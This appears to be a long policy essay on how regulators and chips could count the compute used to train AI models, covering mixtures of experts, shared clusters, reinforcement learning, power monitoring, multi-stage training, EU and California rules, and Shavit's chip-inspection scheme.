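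An inspector who examines a single chip faces a similar problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save the weights in their memory so that inspectors can check them against the developer's records. Without those records, Shavit writes, a weight shard (the part of the model on one chip) is useless to the inspector, who does not know the values of the other shards "or even how many other weight shards there are".

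This is a narrower claim than that a chip can't detect the size of the model. A shard is only a list of numbers. It doesn't include the program, the order of the work or the messages, where most of the clues above come from. An inspector who saved those too could often work out how many chips shared the copy. But the saved material would still come from one chip, and the inspector could learn little from it about the number of copies.

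### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so at each of these layers a token's activations travel to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and the results travel back. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) treats expert parallelism as a separate method alongside data, tensor and pipeline parallelism.

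Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights, but only 32 billion of them are active for any one token. One copy takes up 256 GPUs, twice as many as a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. By the rule of thumb, though, training Kimi K2 takes about 1.9 × 10^11 operations per token, less than a tenth of Llama's 2.4 × 10^12. So even if the size of the whole model can be worked out from one chip, the amount of memory the model fills is a poor guide to its training compute.

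Scaling up from one chip's work is also harder when a layer's experts are split across chips. Suppose a chip holds 4 of a layer's 64 experts, and the router sends each token to 2 experts. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, this chip's experts receive 1 million tokens from a batch of 8 million. They would receive the same number from a batch of 16 million if the layer had 128 experts. A chip that only holds experts can't distinguish the two cases, but a chip that also runs the router can, because the router gives every expert a score.

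Real routers don't spread tokens perfectly evenly, so some chips do more work than others. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer can't give the secure processor a fixed description of this work in advance, because the route depends on the data. The processor would have to record the operations as they happened. A ledger can handle this well enough, since each chip reports its own count and nobody has to assume the counts are equal.

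### Experts that never exchange data

Petrie and colleagues, the designers of flexHEG, concede that developers could use mixtures of experts to get around part of a limit on the size of a system. They write in both their 2024 report and their 2025 overview that a chip may have no straightforward way of knowing that the network it is training is "merely one of the experts in a larger system", because experts exchange no significant amount of data.

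That reason doesn't apply to a model like Kimi K2. Its experts are parts of the same layers, and the chips that hold them exchange activations throughout training. The amount of traffic doesn't matter for the count, because one message is enough to pass on a ledger. The concession applies to complete networks that a developer trains separately and combines only when people use them.

Suppose a developer openly trains 12 specialist networks, for subjects such as law and medicine, with 9 × 10^24 operations each. An ordinary computer reads each question and forwards it to the most suitable network. The total is 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, while each network alone is below even the European one. No messages pass between the networks during training, so by Chandy and Misra's theorem no chip can learn about the work on the other networks. The chips' ledgers would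 be correct for each network, but they would never be combined into a total.

Whether these are 12 models or one is a legal question that no one can settle by counting operations. If the law treats them as one, someone has to give the chips information about which ledgers belong together.

Petrie and colleagues reply that smaller experts perform worse, which should "intuitively" limit how intelligent the combined system can become. A limit could therefore still work if regulators set it low enough to account for such combinations. Petrie and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because the limit might encourage developers to build systems from separate modules, which could be easier to understand and control.

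Separate training plausibly reduces performance. DiLoCo loses some even though its sites periodically exchange updates, and networks that never exchange anything might lose more. But the loss could be small if each network handles a narrow subject and rarely needs what the others have learned. Petrie and colleagues give no measurements for separately trained experts.

Their reply is also about how capable the combined system would be, whereas the laws count the operations used to train it. Training that took 1.08 × 10^26 operations would exceed 10^26 even if the resulting system were weak.

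Lowering the limit would create the same difficulty as a fixed limit on each chip. For 12 networks to total less than 10^26 operations, each would have to stay below about 8.3 × 10^24. That limit would have stopped the training of Llama 3.1 405B at less than a quarter of its total operations, even though it is a single model well below the American threshold. With 100 networks, the limit would have to be 10^24.

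Petrie and colleagues would add reporting to the system if necessary. Developers would give regulators basic information about their training runs and the intended use of each model, and regulators could look for many similar runs happening at the same time. The developer in the example could easily report this, because it decided which networks would work together. The regulator could then add up the 12 totals, using the chips' ledgers as evidence for each one.

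## Shared clusters: to which run does an operation belong?

In the examples of parallel training, every chip works on a single run. On many clusters, several teams or customers share the chips, and a chip may train one model in the morning and another in the afternoon. Its counter adds the operations for both models into one total. To apply a compute threshold, someone has to sort those operations by run, but nothing in the arithmetic identifies which run it belongs to.

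### How a scheduler shares out the chips

A scheduler is the program that divides a cluster among its users. A user submits a job, which is a request to run a program on a given number of chips. The scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough chips are free, then assigns chips to it and starts the program on their hosts. When the job ends, its chips become available to other jobs. The scheduler's log records who submitted each job, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped.

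A chip can also serve several jobs at once. In time-sharing, the jobs take turns on the whole chip. In partitioning, the operator divides the chip's memory and processing units into sections and gives each section to a different job. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran a training program and a text-generating program on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, with the driver (the software that controls the GPU) switching between them.

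Dividing a chip's operation count fairly among jobs requires a separate count for each job, because two jobs can use the chip for the same amount of time and perform very different numbers of operations. Suppose two jobs each get half the time. One trains a model at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The other generates text and performs a tenth as many operations a second, because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The training job uses 50% of the time but performs 91% of the operations.

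### One month on 1,000 chips

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and three training runs share it for 30 days. The table shows how many chips the scheduler gives to each run.

| Period | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Days 11–20 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Days 21–30 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Chip-days | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
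| Operations | 5.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |

By the end of the month, every chip's counter has gone up by about 1.04 × 10^21. Adding up the increases on all 1,000 counters gives 1.04 × 10^24 operations, the correct total for the cluster.

In another month, the scheduler might give run A 28,000 chip-days and the other two runs 1,000 each. Run A would then perform 9.7 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many as before. All 1,000 counters would still give the same readings, so an inspector with access to every counter couldn't tell the two months apart.

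No run can have performed more operations on these chips that month than the cluster's total of 1.04 × 10^24, so the total can sometimes be used to rule out a large run on a small cluster. This limit is less useful for a big cluster. With 100,000 chips, all the figures would be a hundred times higher, and the cluster's total would be 1.04 × 10^26, just above the American threshold, even though the largest run in the table would reach only 5.2 × 10^25.

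The scheduler's log solves the problem in this example, because it lists the chips and hours of each job. An inspector could multiply each chip's hours by its measured rate, or read a chip's counter whenever it changed jobs. Both methods work only if someone knows which jobs make up each run.

### Why a run's set of chips changes

One training run often consists of many jobs. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of language models with 2, 7 and 40 billion weights on a new cluster that later opened to other users. Each time an error interrupted training, someone had to submit a new job and wait until enough servers were free. The scheduler's log would therefore list one run as several jobs, and each job may have run on different chips from the one before.

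Some developers keep spare chips for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on a model with 65 billion weights, describes a run on 60 servers with eight GPUs each and four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. When a server failed, the team swapped in a spare and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The run always used 480 GPUs, but each swap changed which ones. The counters on the GPUs present at the end would therefore omit the work of those the team had removed.

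Meta's record of interruptions is the most detailed of these. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or more than eight a day. Of the total, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades or data changes, and 419 were unexpected. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

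Operators don't always replace a chip after an interruption. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the normal replacement rate at about nine in every 2,000 chips a year. At that rate, Meta would have replaced about 11 of its 16,384 chips in 54 days. The estimate is rough, since the rate comes from other clusters, but it suggests that most interruptions ended with the same chips back in use, in this run or another.

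Interruptions also make chips repeat work, because training resumes from the last checkpoint and the steps since then are lost. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Even if the chips had spent the rest on work that was later lost, their counters would have exceeded the useful total by at most about 11%.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, reports newer figures from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It says that ByteDance's ByteRobust system achieved 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and it reports 38,236 explicit failures for the period. If all of them had affected one run, a failure would have occurred about every three and a half minutes, and the 3% of lost time would have left six seconds to recover from each. The count therefore probably covers many jobs, or includes failures that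 didn't stop the training.

The chips assigned to a run can change even when nothing fails. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions in training, notes that operators of shared clusters often reassign GPU servers to bring a job's chips closer together or to avoid network congestion.

### Final runs, experiments and abandoned branches

Once someone has matched the jobs to a development project, they still have to decide which jobs count toward the training run's total. Developers train small models to test ideas before they start the main run. Sometimes training goes wrong, and they return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training done after it. They also run evaluations, which test the model without changing its weights.

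Suppose a developer's records show the following:

| Work included | Total so far |
|---|---|
| Steps that led to the final weights | 8 × 10^25 |
| Plus one abandoned branch | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Plus small test models | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| Plus evaluations | 1.16 × 10^26 |

The project crosses the American threshold only if the test models count. A chip can't reliably distinguish these categories. A step on the abandoned branch uses the same program and the same kind of data as a step the developer keeps, and the developer may not decide to abandon the branch until days later.

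Experiments can also become part of the final model. During Llama 3's post-training, Meta averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. A chip that trained one of those models contributed to the released model, although its job may have looked like any other test. Meta also tried a training method called PPO but preferred another that needed less compute and performed better. The PPO trials helped Meta choose a method, but their results may not have entered the final weights.

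The ledger that Petrie and Aarne propose would handle some of these cases automatically. It tracks results rather than jobs, so it would include an experiment whose weights went into the average and leave out a branch whose results were never used. But on a shared chip, the secure processor would have to keep a separate ledger for each job. Otherwise, run B's total would include all the operations that the chip had earlier performed for run A.

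### When some chips generate answers and others learn from them

Reinforcement learning makes it harder still to decide what belongs to a run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A developer can divide the work between two groups of chips:

1. The generating chips run the current model and write several answers to each question.
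2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training chips use the answers and scores to calculate gradients and update the weights.
4. The training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, and the cycle begins again.

The generating chips never calculate a gradient. They do the same work as chips that answer customers' questions. If a model explains how to solve an equation, the chip performs the same operations whether a student reads the explanation or the training program scores it, and the text leaves the chip before either happens.

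How often a chip's weights change may be one local clue to whether it is generating answers for training or serving customers. In the cycle above, the chip keeps receiving new weights, whereas a chip that serves customers may run the same weights for weeks. The clue disappears if the developer generates a large batch of answers with a fixed model and trains on them later.

The generating chips' share of the total can be large. By the rule of thumb for training compute, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the training chips use every answer once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. (This leaves out reading the questions and scoring the answers.)

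Generation's share of the compute rises when the developer discards most of the answers. Llama 3's post-training used a related method, rejection sampling, in which the model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and a second model selected the best one for training. With 20 answers of equal length, generation takes 40 operations per weight for each token of the chosen answer, and training on it once takes six. Generation then makes up 87% of the total, so counting only the chips that update weights would miss most of the compute.

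### Who can assign operations to runs

Several parties have part of the information needed to sort operations by run.

| Party | What it can record | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and host | Operations or working time of each program | The program's purpose, and work on other machines |
| Scheduler | Chips and hours of each job | Which jobs belong to the same run |
| Compute provider | Chips and hours of each customer | How the customer divided them among runs |
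| Developer | The purpose of each job and the use of its results | Independent confirmation |

Providers already need records of use for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn these records into a count of operations. For each customer, the provider would multiply the number of chips by their active time, peak rate and utilisation, as in the hardware count for a single run. Avellar and Grunewald propose the same method for checking chip-rental providers' compliance with export rules.

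The provider would add up all the customer's jobs, compare the result with the hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it could assume a standard value or estimate one from power consumption.

This is still a proposal. As of July 2026, American export rules didn't directly regulate access to rented chips, though a bill in Congress would allow such regulation. Avellar and Grunewald have in mind a possible cap on how much computation foreign providers may sell to certain customers, and a total per customer is the right measure for that.

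Applying a compute threshold requires a total for each run, which the same report doesn't give. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 180 days and runs them at 40% of their peak rate, which is 10^15 operations a second per chip. Together the chips perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations. If the customer trained one model, its total was about six times the European threshold of 10^25. If the customer trained ten models of equal size, each took 6.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

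One run can also appear under several customers' names when companies or volunteers train a model together, and a run that lasts from May to August is split between two half-yearly reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers who use more than one of them. That would give each customer's total compute across providers, but not the compute used by each run.

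Labelling training runs in advance would help. An early essay on compute rules in the magazine Asterisk points out that a company's chips may be spread over many small projects, and suggests that anyone with many chips should register training runs before they start. The developer, the data centre or both could do this. If every job then carried its run's registration number, the scheduler could add up the chips and hours for each run, including the chips used for generation in reinforcement learning.

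The developer would still choose the labels, and some would need correcting later, for example when an experiment became part of the final model. An auditor could check a sample of the labels by comparing the checkpoints that each job loaded and saved with the run it was registered under.

### What electricity measurements add

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on the developer's labels could try to recognise training from outside the chips. Several studies from autumn 2026 test how much electrical measurements reveal. They focus mainly on undeclared work, but their results also show what a meter could contribute to a count of declared work.

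Kimpson clamped a current probe around a supply cable of the H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of training, text generation, idling and other work. The training used a small model with 168 million weights. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to the work the operator had declared, which was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The detector flagged each five-second stretch of the recording that looked different from that work.

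It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches with training, compared with 0.6% of those with declared text generation and 0.1% of those with idling. Kimpson also tested it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive stretches looked wrong. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson placed among periods of text generation, typically within three seconds. For 47 of them, however, an alarm was already on when the episode began.

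The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of that time was idling, and less than half an hour was text generation. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

An alarm showed only that the GPU was doing something undeclared. The monitor also reacted to ordinary scientific computing and to a training program that discarded every update and so never improved a model. It may also miss work that is part of training. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as generating them for customers, so there is little reason to expect the current to differ between the two.

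A power meter for a whole building covers far more chips in less detail. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detect training by a regular cycle in power use. Chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, and in the simulations this cycle repeated about once a second. Each simulated data centre had one main workload, either training or answering users, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The detector searched five minutes of power readings for a regular cycle and tracked it if its speed drifted.

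When nobody tried to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of the main training runs, even when the cycle drifted strongly. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute recording, which would mean almost three false alarms a day. A rule that combined a whole day's recordings gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

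These rates come only from simulations, and no one has yet confirmed them with a meter at a real data centre. The detector also covered only frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Meta's training steps took about six seconds each, or 0.17 cycles a second, so detecting such runs might require a wider range.

The building's meter detects a regular cycle, but other work can also produce one, such as answering a large batch of questions in equal portions. Kimpson and colleagues add that the meter can't show which run a cycle belongs to or how large the run is. In the cluster with three runs, all 1,000 chips were training throughout both the month when run A performed 5.2 × 10^23 operations and the month when it performed 9.7 × 10^23. Even a perfect detector of training would give the same result for both months.

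Measuring total energy is closer to counting operations, since every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU. They ran 60 variants of the same type of matrix multiplication, with different number formats, input values and locations in memory. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format.

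One kilowatt-hour of computing energy could therefore power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations. If the inspector knows the chips used a common 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18. The top of that range is still about twice the bottom, so the inspector could confirm the general size of a developer's figure but couldn't tell whether a run near the threshold had crossed it.

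Better information about the declared work further reduces the amount of extra computation that could go undetected. Knowing only the power reading and the number format, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out extra operations equal to 116% of what the GPU could perform in that format. In the most favourable case they considered, where the inspector could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%. On a shared cluster, the inspector would then need the scheduler's log and the developer's labels to divide the energy among the runs.

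## Training on one cluster after another: does a model carry its history?

A developer can train a model on one cluster, save it, and resume training on another weeks or months later. The second cluster's chips need the weights to continue, but not a record of the operations that produced them.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, usually holds the weights, the optimiser's running averages, a step count and the current position in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights and averages together take up about 4 terabytes. Developers who release a model usually publish only the weights, which make up a fifth of that total.

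To resume training, the host computers read the files from storage and copy each chip's part, a long list of numbers, into its memory. Copying the numbers takes almost no arithmetic, so the chip's operation counter hardly moves, however much computation produced them. The new cluster may also divide the model differently, in which case a chip's part won't match what any chip on the old cluster held.

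The size of the files does not show how much training a model received. Suppose a developer trains two models with 100 billion weights each, one on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. By the rule of thumb, the first takes 6 × 10^24 operations and the second 1.2 × 10^25, so only the second exceeds the European threshold. At 2 bytes per weight, each model takes up 200 gigabytes, because training changes the values of the weights, not their number.

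The step count is only a number that the training program writes to a file. Converting it into operations requires knowing the batch size, which may have changed during training, as it did in Meta's run. For example, 500,000 steps cover 2 trillion tokens at 4 million tokens per step, but 8 trillion at 16 million. Developers may also reset the count to zero for a new stage, because the program uses it to schedule the size of the updates.

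A chip could also run the model on test questions and guess its training compute from the score, but the guess would be very rough. Heim writes that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in total training compute.

### Two clusters, one total

Suppose a developer trains a model on cluster A with 6 × 10^25 operations, copies the checkpoint to cluster B, and trains it there with another 5 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. If each cluster has 16,384 chips running at the Llama rate, the first stage takes about 106 days and the second about 88.

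The total passes the 10^26 threshold when cluster B has performed 4 × 10^25 operations, about 71 days into the second stage. That day, cluster B's chips perform the same kind of step as the day before, and their counters add up to less than half the threshold. Even a perfect count of every operation on cluster B would reach only 5 × 10^25 by the end of the stage.

The checkpoint is a message from cluster A to cluster B, so there is a chain of messages, as Chandy and Misra's theorem requires. Like chip B's number 7, the checkpoint contains a result but not the amount of compute used to produce it. The developer can add the compute used on each cluster to get the total, provided it kept a record of cluster A's.

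### Stages, branches and borrowed models

Openly documented models show that this is ordinary practice. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025 along with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 first trained the model on about 6 trillion tokens. It then started four separate runs from that checkpoint on higher-quality data, three with 100 billion tokens each and one with 300 billion. Finally, it averaged the weights from all four runs.

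The longest path from the random starting weights to the end of any branch covers 6.3 trillion tokens. Training the averaged model took 6.6 trillion tokens in all, which required about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The difference is only 5%, but no branch's step count covers the full total. Calculating it correctly requires knowing that there were four branches and that they shared the first stage.

Different companies can also run different stages. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2, which it had built on Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson said at the time that about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. At that ratio, a base model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, would lead to a final model with 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Cursor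 could measure its own share, but for the rest it had to rely on Moonshot's figures or an estimate.

### How California counts later stages

California's Senate Bill 53 counts the compute used for later modifications towards the total. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among these modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. In the two-cluster example, a single developer would therefore have to add the compute from both stages, and the total would make the model a frontier model.

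The answer is less certain if a second company carries out the second stage. Read literally, the definition counts the original training run, whoever performed it, so the total is again 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But it doesn't expressly address a change of developer. Senate Bill 53 also has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, while its vetoed predecessor, Senate Bill 1047, did. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a model already covered by that bill would have become a new covered model after another 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

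Heim argued in 2024 that thresholds should count only pre-training. Companies often fine-tune one model many times for different customers, and he considered it impractical to measure and report each version. He also thought that precision mattered little while training compute was growing by orders of magnitude, and that lawmakers could set the threshold low enough to allow for later improvements. His argument is reasonable when the later stages are small, but if Robinson's figure is right, counting only the base model's training would have missed three-quarters of Composer 2's compute.

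### How the European Commission counts them

The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training but doesn't list everything that counts toward it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, supply much of the missing detail. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

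The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run. Anything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) later does to develop it belongs to the same total, whether before or after release. As a general rule, the provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then give examples:

| Computation | Does the provider have to count it? |
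|---|---|
| Training that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training behind existing weights that the developer builds on or averages | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
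| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The rule would cover the rejected answers from Llama 3's post-training, for example. It exempts public data because developers may be unable to distinguish synthetic text on the internet from other text.

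A chip can't apply most of these distinctions. Generating a training sample takes the same operations whether the developer keeps the text private or publishes it, and a saved model doesn't show which happened. The total from a ledger of signed receipts would also need correcting, because the Commission doesn't count repeated calculations or the training of a larger model that generated some of the data.

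#### When another company changes the model

Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't.

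Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and another continues training it with 5 × 10^24. The second stage uses 83% as much compute as the first, which is enough to make the second company the provider of the modified model. That company must also count the first company's training, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold.

The result changes if the first company uses 9 × 10^24 operations and the second 2 × 10^24. The total is the same, but the second stage is only 22% of the first, so the second company isn't a provider under the one-third test. The first company's own total stays at 9 × 10^24. The model could therefore pass the threshold without either company having to report it. But the test is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

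The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third limit as deliberately high, so that most companies that adapt existing models have no provider duties. Those that do become providers generally have to document only their own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also has to notify the Commission and assess the modified version's risks.

#### Whose records the rules rely on

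Both sets of rules rely first on the developer's own records. In Europe, a provider must estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, the provider should keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model. A developer that decides on a second stage a year later therefore still needs the figure for the first.

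The provider may use either of the two usual counting methods, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations and be within the permitted margin when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information from providers.

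The Commission may still revise the rules. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted a new threshold because tens of models would soon pass the existing one, but that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A legal update from Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the original, but this may be a mistake rather than a sign of a new version.

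### Attaching the history to the weights

For the two-cluster example, people who want the chips to keep the count propose saving the receipts with the checkpoint. Cluster B's secure processors would then start from 6 × 10^25 operations and could detect the total passing 10^26 on day 71.

The receipt has to refer to particular weights, for example through a hash. Developers often convert weights to a smaller number format or rearrange the files for different software, and each conversion changes the hash. A secure processor would have to carry out the conversion, or at least check it, and sign a new receipt. Otherwise, the model would reach the next cluster without a receipt that matches its weights.

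Already published open-weight models have no receipts, and the chips that load them can't create any for the earlier training. An auditor would have to sign the original developer's compute figure, which the chips could then carry forward.

### Reconstructing the history from records

The alternative is to keep the history outside the weights and test whether the two match. Shavit proposed a system for this in 2023, with three parts:

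1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the weights in memory to the host's storage, and calculates their hash. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends a signed copy to a trusted server.
2. The developer keeps a training record for every run, with the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and collect the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights.

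The hash commits the developer to a particular set of weights but contains no information about the amount of training, so the inspector works out the total from the record. The developer has to keep records of small runs too, because one chip's snapshot doesn't show the size of the run.

Shavit also considers a developer who reports one long run as several short ones, each starting from the last one's final weights. He would require every record to begin with random weights that a known program generates from a short starting number. The inspector can generate the same weights and confirm there was no earlier training. A record that began with cluster A's checkpoint would fail this check, so the developer would have to add the record of the first stage. A company that builds on another's open-weight model would find this rule difficult to follow, since it may not have the original training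 record.

#### How many chips to inspect

Because a large run uses many chips, inspectors can detect it by examining a small sample. Shavit calculates the number of inspections, s, needed in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the size of the run in operations, and a is the number of operations a chip performs per day. T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the developer owns, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tm is the number of days between rounds of inspection.

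One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations by a developer with 100,000 chips. He assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of detection. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The run takes 9.9 × 10^24 / (8.64 × 10^19), or about 115,000 chip-days. Over 30 days, that requires about 3,820 chips, or 3.8% of the developer's total.
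2. A chip saves three snapshots in 30 days on average. The chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
3. A chip chosen at random therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding a snapshot from the run.
4. The chance of missing the run in s inspections is 0.964^s. This falls to 10% after about 62 inspections, which makes about 758 a year.

Shavit's table gives 771 chips a year. The small difference is consistent with a common approximation for the logarithm. With either figure, inspectors would examine less than 1% of the chips each year.

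Shavit assumes the chips work at their peak rate, which makes the run seem harder to find than it would be. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 9,500 chips over the same 30 days, and about 295 inspections a year would be enough.

A snapshot from early in a run shows only a model that is still below the limit, so the formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, where snapshots from the second half provide the evidence. To detect a run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to set H to 5 × 10^25, which requires about 138 inspections a year for the same developer.

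For a worldwide system, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast. Finding a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

All these figures depend on a complete register of chips and a reliable way to test the training records. Shavit designed the system to catch developers who might hide a run. When developers train openly, inspectors have the easier task of confirming that the declared records match what the chips did.

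#### Can a false record pass the test?

An inspector could test a record by repeating the whole run, but this would take as much computation as the original training. Shavit instead builds on proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first of each pair on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second. If a record of cluster A's stage had 1,000 such segments of equal length, repeating ten of them would take 6 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the computation in that stage. To protect trade secrets, the inspector would do this on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.

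The repeated segment won't match the original exactly, because small differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its calculations accumulate over many steps. The inspector therefore has to accept any result that is close enough. Other researchers soon found ways to construct false records that passed the original test. Shavit's version has to withstand a developer who knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a false one than on the training. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

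Later work has made progress on both difficulties. In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published tests that rely on a model predicting text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't trained on. An inspector can use them to check whether the model trained on the recorded data between two checkpoints, without repeating the training. The tests caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got identical results from different types of NVIDIA GPU by calculating with extra precision and recording how the first GPU rounded certain numbers. When results match exactly, the inspector doesn't need to allow a margin for differences, which a false record could exploit. However, the language model in this experiment was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than 3,000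 times larger.

Proposals for international agreements already count on such methods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared work. They expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, measurements and reruns to be enough for monitored facilities. But they rely partly on the option of shutting a facility down as a last resort if doubts remain, so their confidence isn't evidence that the record tests work at full scale.

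Reinforcement learning remains particularly difficult to verify. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data before a run starts, by storing its hash on the chips, so that they can't invent a suitable history later. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the data during training, and developers can't commit to answers it hasn't written yet. An inspector would also have to check how many answers the developer generated and threw away, since the European total includes the compute used to generate them even if they weren't used to update the weights.
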